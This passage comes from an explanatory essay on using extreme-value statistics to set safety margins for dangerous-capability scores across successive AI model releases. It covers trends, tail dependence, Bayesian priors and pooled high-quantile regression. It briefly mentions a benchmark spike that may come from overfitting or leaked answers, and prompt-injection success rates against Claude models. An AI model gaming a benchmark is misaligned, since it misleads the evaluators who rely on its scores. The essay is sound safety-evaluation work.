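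A real trend is also easy to miss. With ten independent releases, an ordinary least-squares slope has a standard error of about 0.13 units per release. The location would have to rise by about 0.4 units per release, or 3.6 units over the series, to give an 80% chance of detecting the trend. That rise is more than the distance from the location to the 0.95 quantile. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model*, a study of a simulated atmosphere, calls a related problem the "trend dilemma". The simulation had a slow trend, but a stationary model fit the first 100 yearly maxima best. A fast trend may change the statistics so much over a long record that a simple formula for the GEV parameters no longer describes them.

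Attributing the pattern in a few scores to serial dependence or to a trend may hardly affect the forecast for the next release, but it can greatly change the forecast for later ones. Suppose ten scores have about the mean and variance of the running example and end with 2.57. Under a stationary chain with α = 0.7, the next release's 0.95 quantile is 3.45. If the analyst instead assumes independent scores and attributes half of the variance to a trend, with the location rising by 0.28 per release and σ reduced to 0.71, the quantile is 3.51. Ten releases after the last score, the quantile has fallen to about 2.6 under the chain and risen to 6.05 under the trend model.

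### High quantiles in a drifting series

If scores trend across releases, each release has its own marginal quantile. *Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables* (2025) models climate data this way by letting the GEV parameters vary by year. The 100-year return value for 2025 is then the 0.99 quantile of that year's distribution, and the value for 2125 may be quite different.

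Raillard and colleagues derive a single level for a structure's whole design life. In the stationary case, a structure with a 1% annual chance of failure survives 30 years with probability 0.99^30, or 74%. When the maxima drift, they find the level that all the maxima over those 30 years stay below with the same probability. Suppose a policy covers ten releases, and the running example's location rises by 0.1 with each. The equivalent level is 3.07, which all ten maxima stay below with probability 0.95^10. The 0.95 quantile rises from 2.57 for the first release to 3.47 for the last.

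This calculation multiplies the probabilities for separate blocks, so it assumes the blocks are independent once the model accounts for the changing distribution. Raillard and colleagues checked this assumption for monthly maxima at their sites and found no dependence in the residuals after modelling the seasons, but they had far more than ten values.

A straight-line trend may also be the wrong model of drift. If developers keep what worked in one release and add to it, each score is the previous score plus a new gain. Suppose the gains are independent and normal, with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5. After n releases, the score has a standard deviation of 0.5√n around its expected value, which grows without limit. Subtracting that expected value therefore doesn't make the series stationary, and no single marginal quantile applies across releases.

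The logistic chain describes such a series badly, because it assumes a fixed distribution to which the scores always return. A fit would tend to give a small α, and the estimated σ would depend on how long the series happened to be. It is better to model the gains directly. After a score of 2.57, the next release's 0.95 quantile is 2.57 + 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.5, or 3.69. For the tenth release after that score it is about 8.2. (On a scale with a ceiling, this model can hold only until the scores approach the ceiling.)

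Ten scores are too few to reliably distinguish between a fixed trend, accumulating gains and a stationary chain, so the choice of model has to rest on what is known about the process. *Stationarity is undead* (2015) reaches this conclusion after revisiting three published flood analyses. It warns that a trend model chosen only because it fits the data may not improve estimates of extreme quantiles, because choosing the model adds uncertainty. It recommends a stationary model with error bars that allow for persistence, unless a well-defined mechanism explains the trend.

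By this standard, a statistical model of dangerous-capability scores should probably include a trend, because developers deliberately make AI models more capable. The case for a trend is weaker for vulnerability to prompt injection, where attackers' success rates against successive Claude models fell as often as they rose.

### A joint model of trend and dependence

With enough data, trend and logistic dependence can be fitted together. Meurer, Buschow and colleagues did this for a daily index of extreme heat in *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026). Their observational record covers 86 summers of 92 days each, or 7,912 values, of which about 400 lie above the 95% threshold. They also fitted the statistical model to simulations from nine climate models, with up to 50 runs of the same period from a single climate model.

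They let the parameters change smoothly from year to year and compared two ways of handling the warming. One keeps the threshold fixed and lets the chance of exceeding it vary. The other raises the threshold as the climate warms so that the chance stays at 5%.

With the fixed threshold, dependence between successive days appeared to strengthen over the decades, both in the observations and in the simulations that included human influence, but it stayed nearly constant with the moving threshold. Warming had produced more hot days and longer runs of them, which changed the estimate of α in the fixed-threshold model. Meurer and colleagues warn that strong trends affect the estimated dependence in such models.

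A developer who uses one fixed danger threshold for all releases could make the same mistake. As models become more capable, more of them will cross the threshold, and crossings will follow one another more often even if α has not changed. Subtracting the trend first would avoid this, but only if the developer can estimate the trend.

The estimates from observations were considerably less certain than those from the simulations, because the observations are a single realization of the climate. A developer also has only one history of releases and cannot rerun it 50 times to see how the scores might vary.

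### When the prior supplies the correction

Bayesian methods return an estimate of α however short the series is, because they combine the data with a prior. Russell and Huang used a Beta(1.5, 1) prior, which has a mean of 0.6 and puts about 65% of its probability above 0.5. An α of 0.6 corresponds to a χ of about 0.48. They chose it because they believed the dependence was moderate. That is a reasonable judgment about polar temperatures, but nobody has comparable experience with AI releases.

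We can roughly estimate how much the prior would matter by treating it and the Antarctic posterior as normal distributions. On that basis, the 46 neighbouring pairs in the Antarctic series supplied about three-quarters of the information about α, and the prior supplied the rest. If each pair of neighbouring releases were as informative as one of those pairs, the prior would supply about 80% of the information with five releases, 64% with ten and just over half with 15.

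The prior on the shape parameter ξ matters even more. Russell and Huang used a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.15, cut off at −0.5 and 0.5. By the same calculation, this prior supplied almost half the information about ξ in the Antarctic series and would supply about 80% of it with ten releases.

Suppose a developer with ten releases has just recorded the median score of 0.36. If α is 1, the next release's 0.95 quantile is 2.57. If α is 0.6, the prior mean, the quantile is 1.82. A developer who adopted the prior could therefore lower the safety margin by 0.75 units, mostly because of an assumption made for Antarctic weather. With a prior centred on 0.9, the reduction would be less than 0.2. Any report of the result should include the prior and show how the quantile changes under others.

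### Quoting the quantile over a range of α

The developer can also calculate the conditional quantile for several values of α instead of choosing one. The table does this for the running example, treating μ, σ and ξ as known.

| α | χ | 0.95 quantile after a score of 0.36 | After 2.57 | After 4.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 2.40 | 3.16 | 5.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 2.03 | 3.45 | 5.54 |
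| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 3.37 | 5.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 3.13 | 5.36 |

After a high score, the value of α has little effect on the quantile for the next score. For any α between 0.3 and 0.9, the quantile after a score of 2.57 lies between about 3.1 and 3.5, a range much narrower than the error from estimating the GEV parameters with ten releases. Stronger dependence keeps the next score closer to the last one, which makes both a fall and a large further rise less likely, and these two effects on the quantile nearly cancel.

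The quantile jumps most between independence and weak dependence. After a score of 4.99, lowering α from 1 (independence) to 0.9 raises the quantile from 2.57 to 5.17. So the developer mainly needs to know whether there is any dependence in the tail, and shared lineage is a good reason to expect some. The jump would be smaller under the Gaussian model, whose dependence fades at high levels.

After an ordinary score, the quantile falls steadily from 2.57 to 1.15 as α decreases, so α determines how much the last release should reassure the developer. Ten releases are too few to establish α, so a cautious developer would use the highest quantile over its plausible range, including α = 1. The developer would then keep the marginal quantile of 2.57 after a median or better score, but use about 3.45 after a score of 2.57.

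The range in the table covers only uncertainty about α. A full sensitivity analysis would also vary the trend, which can matter far more than α for releases several steps ahead. It would also include at least one model without tail dependence.

### Pooling developers

Pooling several developers' releases would provide more pairs. Five developers with ten releases each have 45 neighbouring pairs in total, almost exactly as many as the Antarctic series. At best, pooling would therefore give an estimate of α about as precise as Russell and Huang's, with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. That would require α to be the same for every developer, the developers' series to be independent of one another, and the scores to be comparable. For now, the scores are not comparable because the published tests differ.

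Meurer and colleagues faced a similar problem when they combined results from different climate models. They gave each model a weight of 1/(s² + d²), where s is the standard error of that model's result and d is the estimated standard deviation of the true differences between models. The weights are nearly equal when the models differ greatly, and favor the most precise results when the models differ little. The same scheme could combine estimates of α from several developers without assuming that α is the same for all of them.

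The scheme treats the climate models as independent, but many of them share components, so Meurer and colleagues call their combined uncertainty a lower bound. AI developers also share methods and data sources, and sometimes train on one another's outputs, so agreement between their estimates would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

### High-quantile regression on thousands of models

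Another way to get more data is to stop relying on maxima. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, pooled about 5,000 existing evaluations of language models and added more than 2,000 of their own. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the 0.98 quantile of the scores of finished models as a function of the computation used to train the underlying base model. With z as the base-10 logarithm of the number of training operations, the curve is

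q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + βz)))

The curve rises from a floor of y₀ towards a ceiling of y₀ + L. The fit penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until about 2% of the scores lie above it. Like the stationary Markov model, the curve has four parameters to estimate, but it has thousands of scores to estimate them from.

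Zhang and colleagues decided against using the best score at each level of computation. The expected maximum rises with the number of models, so a curve through the maxima would mix real progress with changes in how many models people trained. A single odd result can also set the maximum. One model derived from the small Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.48 on a hard mathematics benchmark, while the next best model from the same base scored 0.08. The model's name includes "Benchmaxx", and Zhang and colleagues mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked answers as possible causes of such spikes, but they do not investigate this one. They also point out that a high quantile, unlike a curve through maxima, has a coverage rate that can be tested on later models.

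Worst-case scores rise with the number of attempts, so the objection about numbers applies equally to them. The coverage objection does not apply to a GEV fit, because later releases should exceed the fitted 0.95 quantile 5% of the time.

Outliers matter more in safety work than they do for Zhang and colleagues, who want to know what a competent developer can reliably achieve. A safety analyst wants to know the worst that could happen, so a single model with an unexpected dangerous ability may be the most important observation in the dataset. The analyst should check an outlier for grading errors and contamination, then keep it if it is real.

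The two methods can also be combined. Zhang and colleagues take the highest scores across models, while a worst-case score is the highest across attempts on one model, so an analyst could record each model's worst-case score and fit a high-quantile curve to those scores.

### How well the curves predicted later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curves to each period and tested them on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Only 2% of models should lie above the curve, so an error of two points could double that share. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a constant level that ignored training computation.

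The earlier curve failed mainly on mathematics, where new models exceeded it too often because the level attainable with a given amount of computation kept rising. In a separate statistical model based on size and release date, the estimated 0.98 quantile on the mathematics benchmark for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end.

On most benchmarks, the curves also stayed above the best scores from about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The main exceptions were again in mathematics. If a dangerous capability improved as quickly as mathematics did, a fitted threshold would soon be obsolete.

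Zhang and colleagues tested each curve from the leaderboard periods only within the range of training computation that the earlier models had covered. This made the tests easier than forecasting a frontier release, because a developer's next flagship model may lie beyond that range, where the curve must be extrapolated.

The models are also far from independent. In the last leaderboard period, 197 of them derived from Llama-3-8B and 185 from Qwen2.5-14B. As when maxima are fitted as if they were independent, ignoring this dependence need not bias the curve in a large and varied sample, but it makes the curve look more certain than it is. Ignoring it also means the method estimates a level for the whole population, without adjusting for the score of a model's parent.

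A single developer could not use this method on its own releases alone. With ten releases, an average of only 0.2 would score above the true 0.98 quantile, so the fitted curve would depend almost entirely on the few highest scores. But if many models took the same dangerous-capability test, an analyst could use all their scores to estimate how scores rise with training computation, subtract that trend from the developer's ten scores and study dependence in the residuals. The developer would then not have to estimate both trend and dependence from the same few releases, although α would remain very uncertain.
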